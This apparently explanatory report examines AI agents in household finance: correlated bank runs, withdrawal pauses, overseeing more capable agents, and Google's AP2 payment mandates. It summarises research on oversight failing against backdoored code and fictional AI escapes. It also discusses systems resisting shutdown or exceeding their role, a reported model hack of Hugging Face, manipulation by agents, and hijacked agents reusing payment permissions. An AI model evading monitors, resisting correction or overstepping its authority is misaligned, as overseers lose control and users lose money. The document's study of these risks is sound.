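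For now, several of the largest US banks do not let outside agents move money, but they may offer automated transfers of their own. JPMorgan is testing a tool called Smart Cash that automatically moves customers' money between checking accounts and the bank's own higher-yielding investments, according to CeFPro.

If agents gain that power at most banks, people may have very little time to react. *AgentBank*, by Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026), proposes a blockchain-based bank for AI agents and simulates a run on it. In the simulation, automated depositors claimed the bank's entire reserve within 27 seconds of a loss becoming public, while human depositors took 2.6 hours. Much of that difference comes from the assumption that a typical agent reacts in one minute and a typical person in six hours. Even if agents were ten times slower, a manager would have only a few minutes to decide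 whether to suspend withdrawals.

### When every agent uses the same model

Banks can keep little cash because their customers usually need money at different times. That works less well if the customers' agents make similar decisions. Suppose that N agents each withdraw an amount with variance s², and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the average withdrawal is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

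As the number of agents grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not. Xiang and colleagues show that when agents' needs were unrelated, 1,000 of them could share a reserve 22% as large as the total they would have needed separately. In a large pool, the figure was 40% when the correlation between agents' needs was just 0.05, and 88% when it was 0.5.

Agents built on the same model are an obvious source of correlated behavior. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that adding more agents cannot dilute this risk and monitoring cannot remove it. They conclude that the financial system should limit its dependence on any one model before trouble starts. Their argument is mathematical, and its numbers are only illustrative. Their claim about monitoring also assumes that nobody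 can stop an irreversible action in time, which is more plausible for an instant payment than for a transfer that takes a day.

An experiment with computer servers shows how closely such agents can move together. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a test in which 16 agents had one job each and a choice of two servers, one able to handle six jobs a round and the other two. When copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten whose jobs were rejected then switched to the smaller server, and the eight still waiting after that switched back. This happened in all 12 groups. The agents finished sooner when the researchers hid the figures. Savings agents that read the same table of interest rates might crowd into one bank in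 the same way.

With two other models, the researchers spread out the requests by giving each agent a different number, without telling it what the number was for. This could help with routine savings transfers, which agents could make on different days. It would probably not stop a run, because an agent that withdraws last loses money for its user.

Agents that behave alike can also protect a bank, as 15 copies of DeepSeek did when they all left enough money in place. The danger is that one model's judgement decides the outcome for everyone. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that agents' effect on the system depends less on their intelligence than on how they are distributed, connected and governed.

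### Would one agent for everyone do better?

A single agent acting for all 100 depositors in the example would have no reason to start a run. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison used settings outside banking, such as a shared research budget and a group food order.

A single agent serving everyone usually did better than separate agents did. With the research budget, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result when one copy served everyone, 30% when separate copies could message each other, and 7% when they could not. Larger teams also had more agents that never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

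Messages often failed to help because agents acted before reading them. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent this request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule.

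No single remedy worked in every case. In a medical booking test, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them, and stricter booking instructions then helped them outperform the single agent. A bank would similarly need rules designed for runs, because letting depositors' agents talk to each other would not be enough.

Putting one agent in charge of everyone's deposits would also conflict with loyalty to each customer. To protect the group, the agent would sometimes have to refuse a customer who wanted to withdraw first, even if withdrawing was best for her. Every depositor would then rely on the same model, a dependence that Nagaraj and Lee want to limit.

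### The Flash Crash of 2010

Stock markets have already faced automated selling too fast for people to stop. On 6 May 2010, traders were nervous about Greece's debts, and shares had been falling during the day. Between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., more shares hit the points at which exchanges slowed automatic trading, according to slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator.

At 2:32, a fund manager's computer program began selling about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index, to protect an investment against further falls. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the next 13 minutes. In total, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought only 50,000, so short-term traders had to buy the rest. Offers to buy shares in a large fund that tracks the same index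 fell to a quarter of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. By the time trading resumed, some of the selling pressure had eased and more buyers had come forward, and prices stabilised (Drum, 2010). The original program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising.

The pause probably helped, because the recovery began so soon after it, but one event is not enough to prove it. The five-second pause applied only to futures, and it did not prevent buyers from disappearing from the market for individual shares at about 2:45.

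The SEC extended the idea to individual shares in June 2010. Under the new rules, if a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Starting in 2013, exchanges replaced these halts with a system that blocks trades outside a set range around a share's recent average price, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of that range.

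Such pauses work because a fall in price attracts buyers. Nobody has a similar reason to deposit money in a bank that has just stopped paying its customers. A depositor also receives the full value of her deposit if she withdraws early enough, so a pause can leave her just as keen to withdraw when it ends. In FRAIL, the bank already processed withdrawals of at most a quarter of the original deposits in each round, and most of the banks still failed. To help, a pause in withdrawals has to give someone time to act, for example by lending the bank cash or proving that it is sound.

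### Stops for household deposits

The oldest remedy is to suspend withdrawals once the bank's cash runs out. In the example with 100 depositors, the bank could promise in advance to pay the first 20 and then close until next year. It would never have to sell loans at a loss, and each person who waited would get 1.10. Only people who needed the money would have a reason to withdraw. But if 25 people needed it for rent, five would not get it, and they would probably be the ones with the slowest agents or no agent.

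A suspension that people expect may also start the run it is meant to prevent, because everyone tries to withdraw first. Xiang and colleagues note that the United States abolished a similar power for money-market funds in 2023. They prefer to share losses equally. If a bank has lost 5% of its assets, every depositor gets 95%, so nobody gains by withdrawing first. But this works only if the bank recognises the loss at once. In their simulation, a 30-minute delay reduced human depositors' recovery to 90.2%, and an ordinary bank may take months to recognise bad loans. Households also expect a checking account to pay out in full, and insurance already promises that to most of them.

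Another option is to charge people who withdraw during a run for the losses they cause. In the example, once the bank's cash is gone, each $1 of loans raises only $0.60. If customers bore that whole cost, a woman who needed $1,500 for rent would have to give up $2,500 of her savings. A fee like this might be acceptable for a company moving millions, but household bills would have to be exempt.

A short notice period seems more suitable for households. A bank could hold an agent's large transfers to new accounts for 24 hours and let ordinary bills through at once. Someone moving $10,000 to an account that pays 4% would lose about $1.10 in interest. The delay would give the bank and its regulator a day to find cash or correct a false rumour. The size threshold would have to apply to the day's total, since an agent could otherwise split a large transfer into small ones.

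Savers could also volunteer to leave their money in place, as they already do with fixed-term accounts. FRAIL suggests that banks publish how much money customers have committed, because the agents were calmer when they knew that others were staying. Savers may not be able to reach committed money in an emergency, so a household should commit only what it can do without.

Deposit insurance would still be the main protection against runs. Companies that supply agents should make sure their agents check whether a deposit is insured before reacting to bad news about a bank. Customers would lose almost nothing from this check, and researchers could test it by adding deposit insurance to FRAIL.

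The notice period has a weakness that is hard to remove. Customers should be able to skip the wait in an emergency, such as a broken boiler, by approving the transfer themselves. But in a panic, thousands of customers would get approval requests from their agents and could accept them within minutes. Even without agents, Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw $40 billion in a day.

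## Overseeing an agent more able than its overseers

A bank's managers could work out whether a wave of withdrawals made sense if they had a day instead of a few minutes. But more time would not help people who could never follow an agent's reasoning. No agent so much more capable than its overseers runs a public institution or manages a household's pension today. Political theorists have, however, long studied a milder version of the problem, in which elected politicians supervise experts who know more than they do.

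### How politicians supervise a central bank

Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates and still keep control of it, though few legislators could do the job themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that this works because the bank publishes its minutes, its leaders testify to the legislature, and politicians can replace them. Legislators need not understand every decision, because their staff economists can help them judge whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. The checks also work separately, so a governor who publishes obscure minutes still has to answer questions and may lose the job for answering badly.

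Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited public role such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve it and would have to renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not depend on the system being hostile.

The checks that work separately for a central bank would tend to fail together for an agent more able than its overseers. Its published reasons would be of little use to people who could not follow them, legislators could not tell a good answer from a bad one, and nobody would know when a penalty was due. Rost concludes that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. Nobody needed to state this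 assumption because it had always held.

### Six tests and four failures

Rost puts the imaginary authority through six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. It has to pass all of them.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the authority justify its power in terms that citizens can assess? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
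| Corrigibility | Can people correct the authority or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs effectively contest its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if the authority breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

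The subsidiarity failure would happen gradually. A legislature that saw the system do one job well would sensibly give it another. In a crisis, the system might exceed its role, and if it succeeded, politicians would probably approve its actions afterwards. An independent body that enforces clear limits could slow this down. A household could drift in the same way, by letting an agent that manages the pension well take over the mortgage and then the insurance.

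The authority would not be resilient because so much would depend on a single system. Several systems that checked one another would be safer, but the authority would then no longer be a single body.

Rost leaves open the possibility that the system would be corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction or shutdown. This is hardly reassuring either. A system able to resist shutdown might accept it because it valued being correctable, but instilling that value is the unsolved problem of alignment. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system this capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the premise that it is able to. Rost also allows that the system might decide, for its own reasons, to accept correction in order to keep people's trust.

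Rost's tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and central banks largely pass the accountability test. He uses this to answer the suspicion that he chose tests an incomprehensible machine was bound to fail. It is a fair defence of the tests, but the two failures that need new theory still follow almost directly from how he defines the system. His observation that separate checks would fail together is more useful, because it could apply to much less extreme cases, including a bank that no longer understands its own lending model.

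Others doubt that the extreme case will arise. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. It predicts that people and organisations will keep control of AI, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling it. If that is right, the gap in ability between agents and their overseers may stay closer to the one between central bankers and legislators. A household could still have trouble overseeing an agent that outperforms its members and their advisers at just one important task.

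### Thirty years of pension advice

Suppose a couple saves $6,000 a year for a retirement 30 years away. Their agent tells them to move their savings from a cheap index fund, which follows the market, to a mix of investments that it will adjust every month. Neither they nor anyone they know can judge the plan. Rost relies on three ideas that imply different accounts of what is wrong with this.

Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires those who hold political power to justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens must be able to follow those reasons. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it all. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, is an example of the first kind because its developer kept the method secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest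 court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with warnings, but could not rely on them to determine the sentence. Disclosing the method could solve that problem, but disclosure would not help the couple if they could not understand the agent's real reasons. A clear one-page summary might leave out the real reasons for the advice.

Still, Rawls was writing about political power, and a couple are free to take advice they do not understand. Public reason would matter much more if a government made one agent the default manager of everyone's pension.

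The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that fits the couple's case better. In his view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. The couple already have reason to save for old age, so the agent passes if following it leaves them better prepared. They need not understand the plan, but they need some way to judge the agent's record. Rost considers Raz's test the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but a pension also poses the most difficulty for it.

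Say the agent really is good and earns half a percentage point a year more than the index fund on average. That is worth having, because the couple's savings would grow to about $399,000 at 5% a year but only $366,000 at 4.5%. But suppose the difference between the two investments also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year. After n years, the uncertainty in the average difference (its standard error) is

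5 / √n percentage points

After 30 years, the standard error is 0.91 points, nearly twice the agent's real advantage. If the yearly differences are independent and normally distributed, this good agent would still trail the index fund about 29% of the time. A bad agent that trailed the fund by an average of half a point a year would come out ahead just as often. The couple would have to wait 400 years for the good agent's advantage to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously.

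The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used, so someone with a kind master is still not free. By this standard, the couple's freedom depends on whether they can effectively contest the agent's decisions, however good its advice is. An agent that can move their pension without asking has more power over them than one that can only recommend a change. The company behind the agent also has power over them if it can alter the agent with an update.

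Applying Pettit's idea, the couple can insist on keeping the right to refuse a transfer, dismiss the agent and return to the index fund. They do not need to understand the agent's plan to do any of these. But the right to refuse gives them little protection if they never have grounds for using it, and even less if they have come to depend on the agent for everything else.

### People already trust experts they cannot check

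People do not generally need to understand advice before they can reasonably rely on it. Most patients cannot tell whether a surgeon has recommended the right operation, and most savers cannot judge a fund manager. There is therefore a serious objection that demanding more of an AI agent is unfair, particularly if it gives better advice than human experts. But people's trust in experts depends on track records, sanctions and competition between experts, which may not work as well for the couple's agent.

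The couple could ask a rival agent to examine the pension plan, just as a patient can ask a second surgeon to read the same scan. This would be useful if another company had built the rival independently, but two agents running on the same model would probably share some blind spots. If the agents disagreed, the couple might have to choose between two arguments they could not follow.

A surgeon may perform one operation hundreds of times and learn within weeks how most patients have done. An agent that advises a million couples on their pensions has more cases, but if it puts them all into similar investments over the same 30 years, their results will rise and fall together. A million pensions might then reveal little more about its skill than one does. Its supplier would also replace the underlying model many times, so part of the record would belong to earlier versions. Human fund managers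 have some of the same problems, which is a reason to trust them less too.

A doctor who treats patients badly can lose their licence, and a fund manager who commits fraud can go to prison. If an agent gave bad advice, the penalty would have to fall on its supplier, and someone would first have to show that the advice was bad. In a malpractice case, other doctors can explain what a competent doctor would have done, but no human expert could do this for an agent whose advice was beyond any expert's competence.

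Patients' trust in a doctor depends on other people who can check the doctor's work, even if the patients cannot. The objection holds for any agent whose work human experts can still check, which probably includes almost all pension advice at present. It fails if the experts can no longer check the agent's work, unless other AI systems can do so instead.

Rost adds the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing more does not give anyone the right to be in charge, which applies however good an agent becomes. A surgeon recommends an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Similarly, the couple could follow their agent's advice for 30 years and still keep the right to decide.

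### When checking is easier than doing

Some superhuman work is easy to oversee. As Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 2026. Finding a proof like that is extremely hard, but checking one can be mechanical. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and AI companies published many of their 2026 results in this form. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

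Some of an agent's work in household finance is easy to check. A simple program can add up an investment's fees or compare a payment with an invoice, however capable the agent that chose them. It is much harder to check whether a couple should hold fewer shares at 50 or retire at 63, because the results come years later and depend partly on luck, and nobody sees what the other choice would have produced.

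People can narrow the problem by checking an agent's work against rules they can understand. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends this for programming. Reviewers cannot judge every change that a very capable system makes to a program, but they can judge the decisions and requirements that each change has to satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer in number. The paper argues that people's authority should stay the same as AI improves, but that exercising it should take less effort.

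The couple's rules might limit fees to 0.3% a year and shares to 70% of the pension, and forbid investing with borrowed money. Separate software could then block any trade that broke them. This would stop many disasters, but two plans that obey every rule could still differ by $33,000 in what the couple has at retirement. The couple would also need to revise the rules as their lives change, and they might ask the agent for advice on that too.

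*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is about a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Its protocol accepts a claim only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of accepting a false claim. If that chance were 20% and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks about once in 3,000 attempts. But five checks that all depend on the same forecast of share prices would offer little more protection than one.

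### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists such methods, including having models debate each other or criticise their own work. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly such oversight fails as the capability gap grows.

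They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the rating of the system it oversees is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer and an agent with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 200 points below the agent wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

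Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for overseeing and evading oversight in each game. The distinction matters because a model that is much better in general may be only slightly better at deceiving an overseer. The researchers fitted lines relating the general ratings to the game ratings, then used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a 400-point gap in general rating.

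| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify and vote out one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

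Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but a judge could be right half the time by guessing, which almost never works in the other games. Estimated success generally fell further as the gap widened, levelling off at about 50% in Debate.

Greater ability helped overseers and their opponents by different amounts. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Wargames, more capable monitors did better, while more capable AIs were not much better at escaping. On the main set of questions in Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage. Backdoor Code was the worrying exception, because greater ability helped attackers much more than inspectors. More capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though they were no better at hiding a working one. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which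 extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

The estimates are rough. In the Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% figure seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond those matches. The researchers also told the models to be deceptive, and role-playing an escape in a story is very different from escaping. None of the games resembles managing a pension, where the agent may be wrong without being deceptive. Still, the variation between games is a good reason to test oversight separately for each important task.

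### Chains of overseers

The percentages in the table already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks a stronger one still. Each step covers a smaller gap in ability, but every step has to succeed.

A simplified example shows when placing models between the overseer and the system to be checked helps. Suppose a task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able model. If the system is 400 points more able than the overseer, the gap cancels out the advantage, and direct oversight works half the time. With one model in between, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, overall success falls to 56%. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, adding one model reduces success from 9% to 6%.

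Engels and colleagues also consider what happens when people have to repeat the process. If the couple's supplier upgraded their agent every year, and each new version had a 2% chance of getting a serious fault past its overseers, the chance of avoiding such a failure through 30 upgrades would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A household might recover from one bad upgrade, so a failure would be less final than permanently losing control of a system. But an agent that manages a pension still needs a much lower failure rate than a service that someone uses once.

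Later research has concentrated on making the methods more reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes theoretical work from 2025 on when debate can still reach the right answer if one side makes an argument too tangled for the judge to check. The paper also proposes its own method, with formal guarantees, for overseeing agents as they carry out a series of actions. These results may eventually make oversight safer, but a mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and a household could not easily tell whether they held for its own agent.

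### Using AI to oversee AI

The couple could instead ask another AI system to watch their agent. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tested something similar, in simulations and with human participants. A second model, the warden, followed a conversation between a user and an AI that might be trying to persuade the user to act against their own interests. Although the warden could not see the other model's private reasoning, an ordinary model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training, significantly reduced how often the persuasion worked.

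This is encouraging because it suggests that a useful overseer can be cheap and need not be the best model available. A warden might alert the couple that their agent kept pressing them to choose one fund without mentioning its fees. But it would not necessarily be able to determine whether the fund was a good investment, and a model that can detect manipulation might miss an honest mistake. Kolt's warning that AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch also applies here.

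Asking a second agent to argue against the plan might help more with the substance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments in which a weaker judge either questioned one model or watched two models argue for opposite answers. Judges who relied on a single model that defended the wrong answer half the time were less accurate than those who watched a debate. In tests with human advisers, many errors happened because the adviser obscured the evidence that mattered. A couple who ask their agent whether its own plan is sound are in much the same position as the judges who relied on one model, and would probably learn more from a second agent instructed to make the best case for staying in the index fund.

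Adding more warnings can also make oversight worse if they all go to one tired person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a system that decides which of an agent's actions to send to a human for approval. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go through without review, but if it sends too many, the reviewer starts approving everything, so it is safest to send only some. This result depends on the paper's plausible assumption that reviewers get more tired as requests pile up, not on measurements of real people. For the couple, it would mean reserving warnings for large or irreversible changes and letting software check the rest.

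*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a related distinction between an organisation's capacity for oversight and the oversight it carries out. A company may have the staff and software to check its agents but skip the checks because they are slow or expensive. The couple might similarly pay for an excellent warden and stop reading its messages after a month. A regulator would therefore need to know both whether a supplier offers human or AI oversight and how often that oversight changes what the agent does.

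### Superhuman ability spread over many agents

Rost's imaginary authority is a single system, so people would at least know what to test and what to switch off. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi (2025) argues that very advanced AI may instead emerge from many specialised agents working together. An ant colony can build a complex nest though no ant understands the whole design. Groups of agents might likewise manage a pension or trade in a market more skilfully than any member could alone.

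Tests of individual agents could miss problems that arise when the agents work together. One agent might read tax rules, another might forecast wages and a third might choose funds. An expert could understand each one's work, but the plan that resulted from thousands of exchanges between them might be too complex for anyone to understand. Testers would have to examine the group, and that work grows quickly with the number of agents. Even 20 agents form 190 pairs, not counting larger combinations or the order in which the agents exchange messages.

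Gharbawi also expects responsibility to be harder to assign, because agents that each behave harmlessly on their own could cause harm together. Groups of agents can also keep working when some members fail. This is useful in a breakdown, but it could make a group harder to stop if the other agents took over the work of one that was switched off.

The evidence for collective ability is mixed. Fable 5.2 and its thousand subordinate agents produced a working operating system in eight days, but in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, separate agents often did worse than a single one. Much seems to depend on how the agents coordinate. As Gharbawi acknowledges, critics also point out that a group's members may develop conflicting goals.

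Rost suggests having several systems check one another. This need not create the same problem if the agents can question and block each other's decisions instead of only contributing to a shared result. A bank that wants the benefits of several agents should keep at least one outside the group, with its own source of information and the power to stop a transaction. The bank should also retest the whole group whenever it adds or replaces a member.

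### Buying time

If AI improves faster than people learn to oversee it, one response is to slow the improvement. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do this. That month the public also learned that an OpenAI model had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the hack should change people's view of the risks.

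In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US law that would require AI companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models and let outsiders test them. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, much like bank supervisors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei does not say what the thresholds should be.

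Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, also calls for limits. It argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding, which is close to Rost's conclusion. OpenAI therefore proposes a limit on that gap, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The company would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may track general ability, but the four oversight games suggest that general ability is a poor guide to how hard a model is to oversee at a particular task. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold should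 depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, which addresses the problem more directly.

Critics object to Amodei's plan for different reasons. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules while smaller ones could not. The plan would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection, though a growing company could still face high costs once the rules applied to it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposed assessments and audits but doubts that they would have enough force, since a company could write its risk reports to satisfy the law without revealing much.

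Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to verify because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

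The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated what these delays would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following median estimates.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
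| A 60- to 90-day wait | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later, and nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later |

The training delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues during it. The waiting periods have more effect because they would apply to successive AI models. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain and thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the training delay.

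Lifland wants governments to go much further by pausing AI research and development, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Semafor's *View* compared an earlier version of the group's plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Political prospects looked poor in September, when President Trump rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown and China's President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

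The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Ninety days would be long enough to test whether a new agent favours sellers who pay, or whether a warden could catch it manipulating users. Testers would learn almost nothing in that time about the results of a 30-year pension plan. Anthropic says it delayed training mainly to protect its model from theft and to improve alignment. Diario TI reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. If these staff find better ways to check what a model is doing, the delay could be worth more than the 2 or 3 days in Lifland's estimate.

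## Signed mandates and agent identity

A couple who cannot follow their agent's reasoning can still limit what it may buy, as long as something other than the agent enforces the limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed attempt to do this for online shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The current version, 0.2, lets an agent buy things while its user is away. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that the version number is still pre-release, so the details may change.

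### One purchase under AP2

AP2 relies on digital signatures. To sign a document, a person's device combines it with a secret number, the private key, to produce a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone alters the document or signs it with a different key, the check fails.

Sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe the purchase of a pair of limited-edition trainers. Suppose the buyer will be at work when they go on sale. Her agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits without approving a particular order. The checkout mandate names the exact shoe, the size and the shop. The payment mandate lets that shop receive up to $200. Both expire after an hour, and both contain the agent's public key, so another program could not use them.

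She reads the mandates on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, which could be a screen in her phone's wallet app. No language model may run this screen, so a hijacked agent should not be able to show her one thing and have her sign another. She approves with her fingerprint, her phone signs both mandates, and she goes to work.

The shoes go on sale at $199. The agent adds them to a basket, and the shop sends back a signed checkout listing the item, the price and the returns policy. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates with its own key, which apply her permission to this one order. The companion shopping standard, Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's signed terms in full, so the shop cannot later claim it offered different terms.

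Different companies now check different parts of the order, as AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out.

| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| The wallet or other company that holds her card details, sometimes with the card network | The signatures are valid, $199 is within the $200 limit, and the payee is the shop she named |
| The shop | The order matches the checkout it signed, and she allowed this shoe from this shop |
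| The shop's payment processor | The payment belongs to this order |

The agent should never see her card number. If the payment mandates pass, the wallet releases a payment token that stands in for the card and works only for this order. If the shop or the wallet cannot determine whether the order meets her limits, either can ask her to approve it.

Afterwards the payment processor signs a receipt for the money, and the shop signs one for the order. Together with the mandates, these show what she allowed, what the agent ordered and what the shop agreed to supply, but not which other offers the agent passed over. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long each company must keep the documents or how a customer would obtain them. The record is evidence for a dispute, but AP2 does not determine who pays.

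### How this differs from sharing a password

If the woman had given the agent her password for the shop, as some bank customers did with their bank passwords, the shop would have seen an ordinary login. The software company Descope calls this kind of access impersonation rather than delegation, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). The agent could have bought anything with her saved card, changed the delivery address and logged in again months later. Under AP2, it can buy only one pair of shoes, and only within an hour.

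AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code with fixed rules to check its payments. This makes the capability gap matter less, because even a simple program can detect that a $210 purchase exceeds a $200 limit.

The protection still has weak points because the agent writes the mandates that will constrain it. A hijacked or badly designed agent could ask for far more authority than it needs, and the woman would have to read the screen carefully to notice and refuse.

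Who signs the mandate also matters. Her own phone signed it in the shoe purchase, but AP2 also lets the company behind an agent sign once the user has approved the mandate on the company's screen, and the sample data use this method. If Meta did this for Muse, shops would rely on Meta's word that its users had agreed.

An agent might also try to use one permission twice. AP2 forbids this but leaves much of the enforcement to the code around the agent's own model. Wallets and card networks may reject the second order, but they do not have to. If none of them rejected it, a hijacked agent could buy two pairs of shoes on one approval.

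AP2 covers only part of what a personal agent does. It supports card payments, with instant bank transfers planned, and does not yet cover an agent that passes its permission to a subagent.

### Identity, limits and records

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three functions for systems outside the agent: linking actions to particular agents and people, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and undoing harm. AP2 mainly serves the second function, which the promises that kept money in FRAIL's simulated bank also served.

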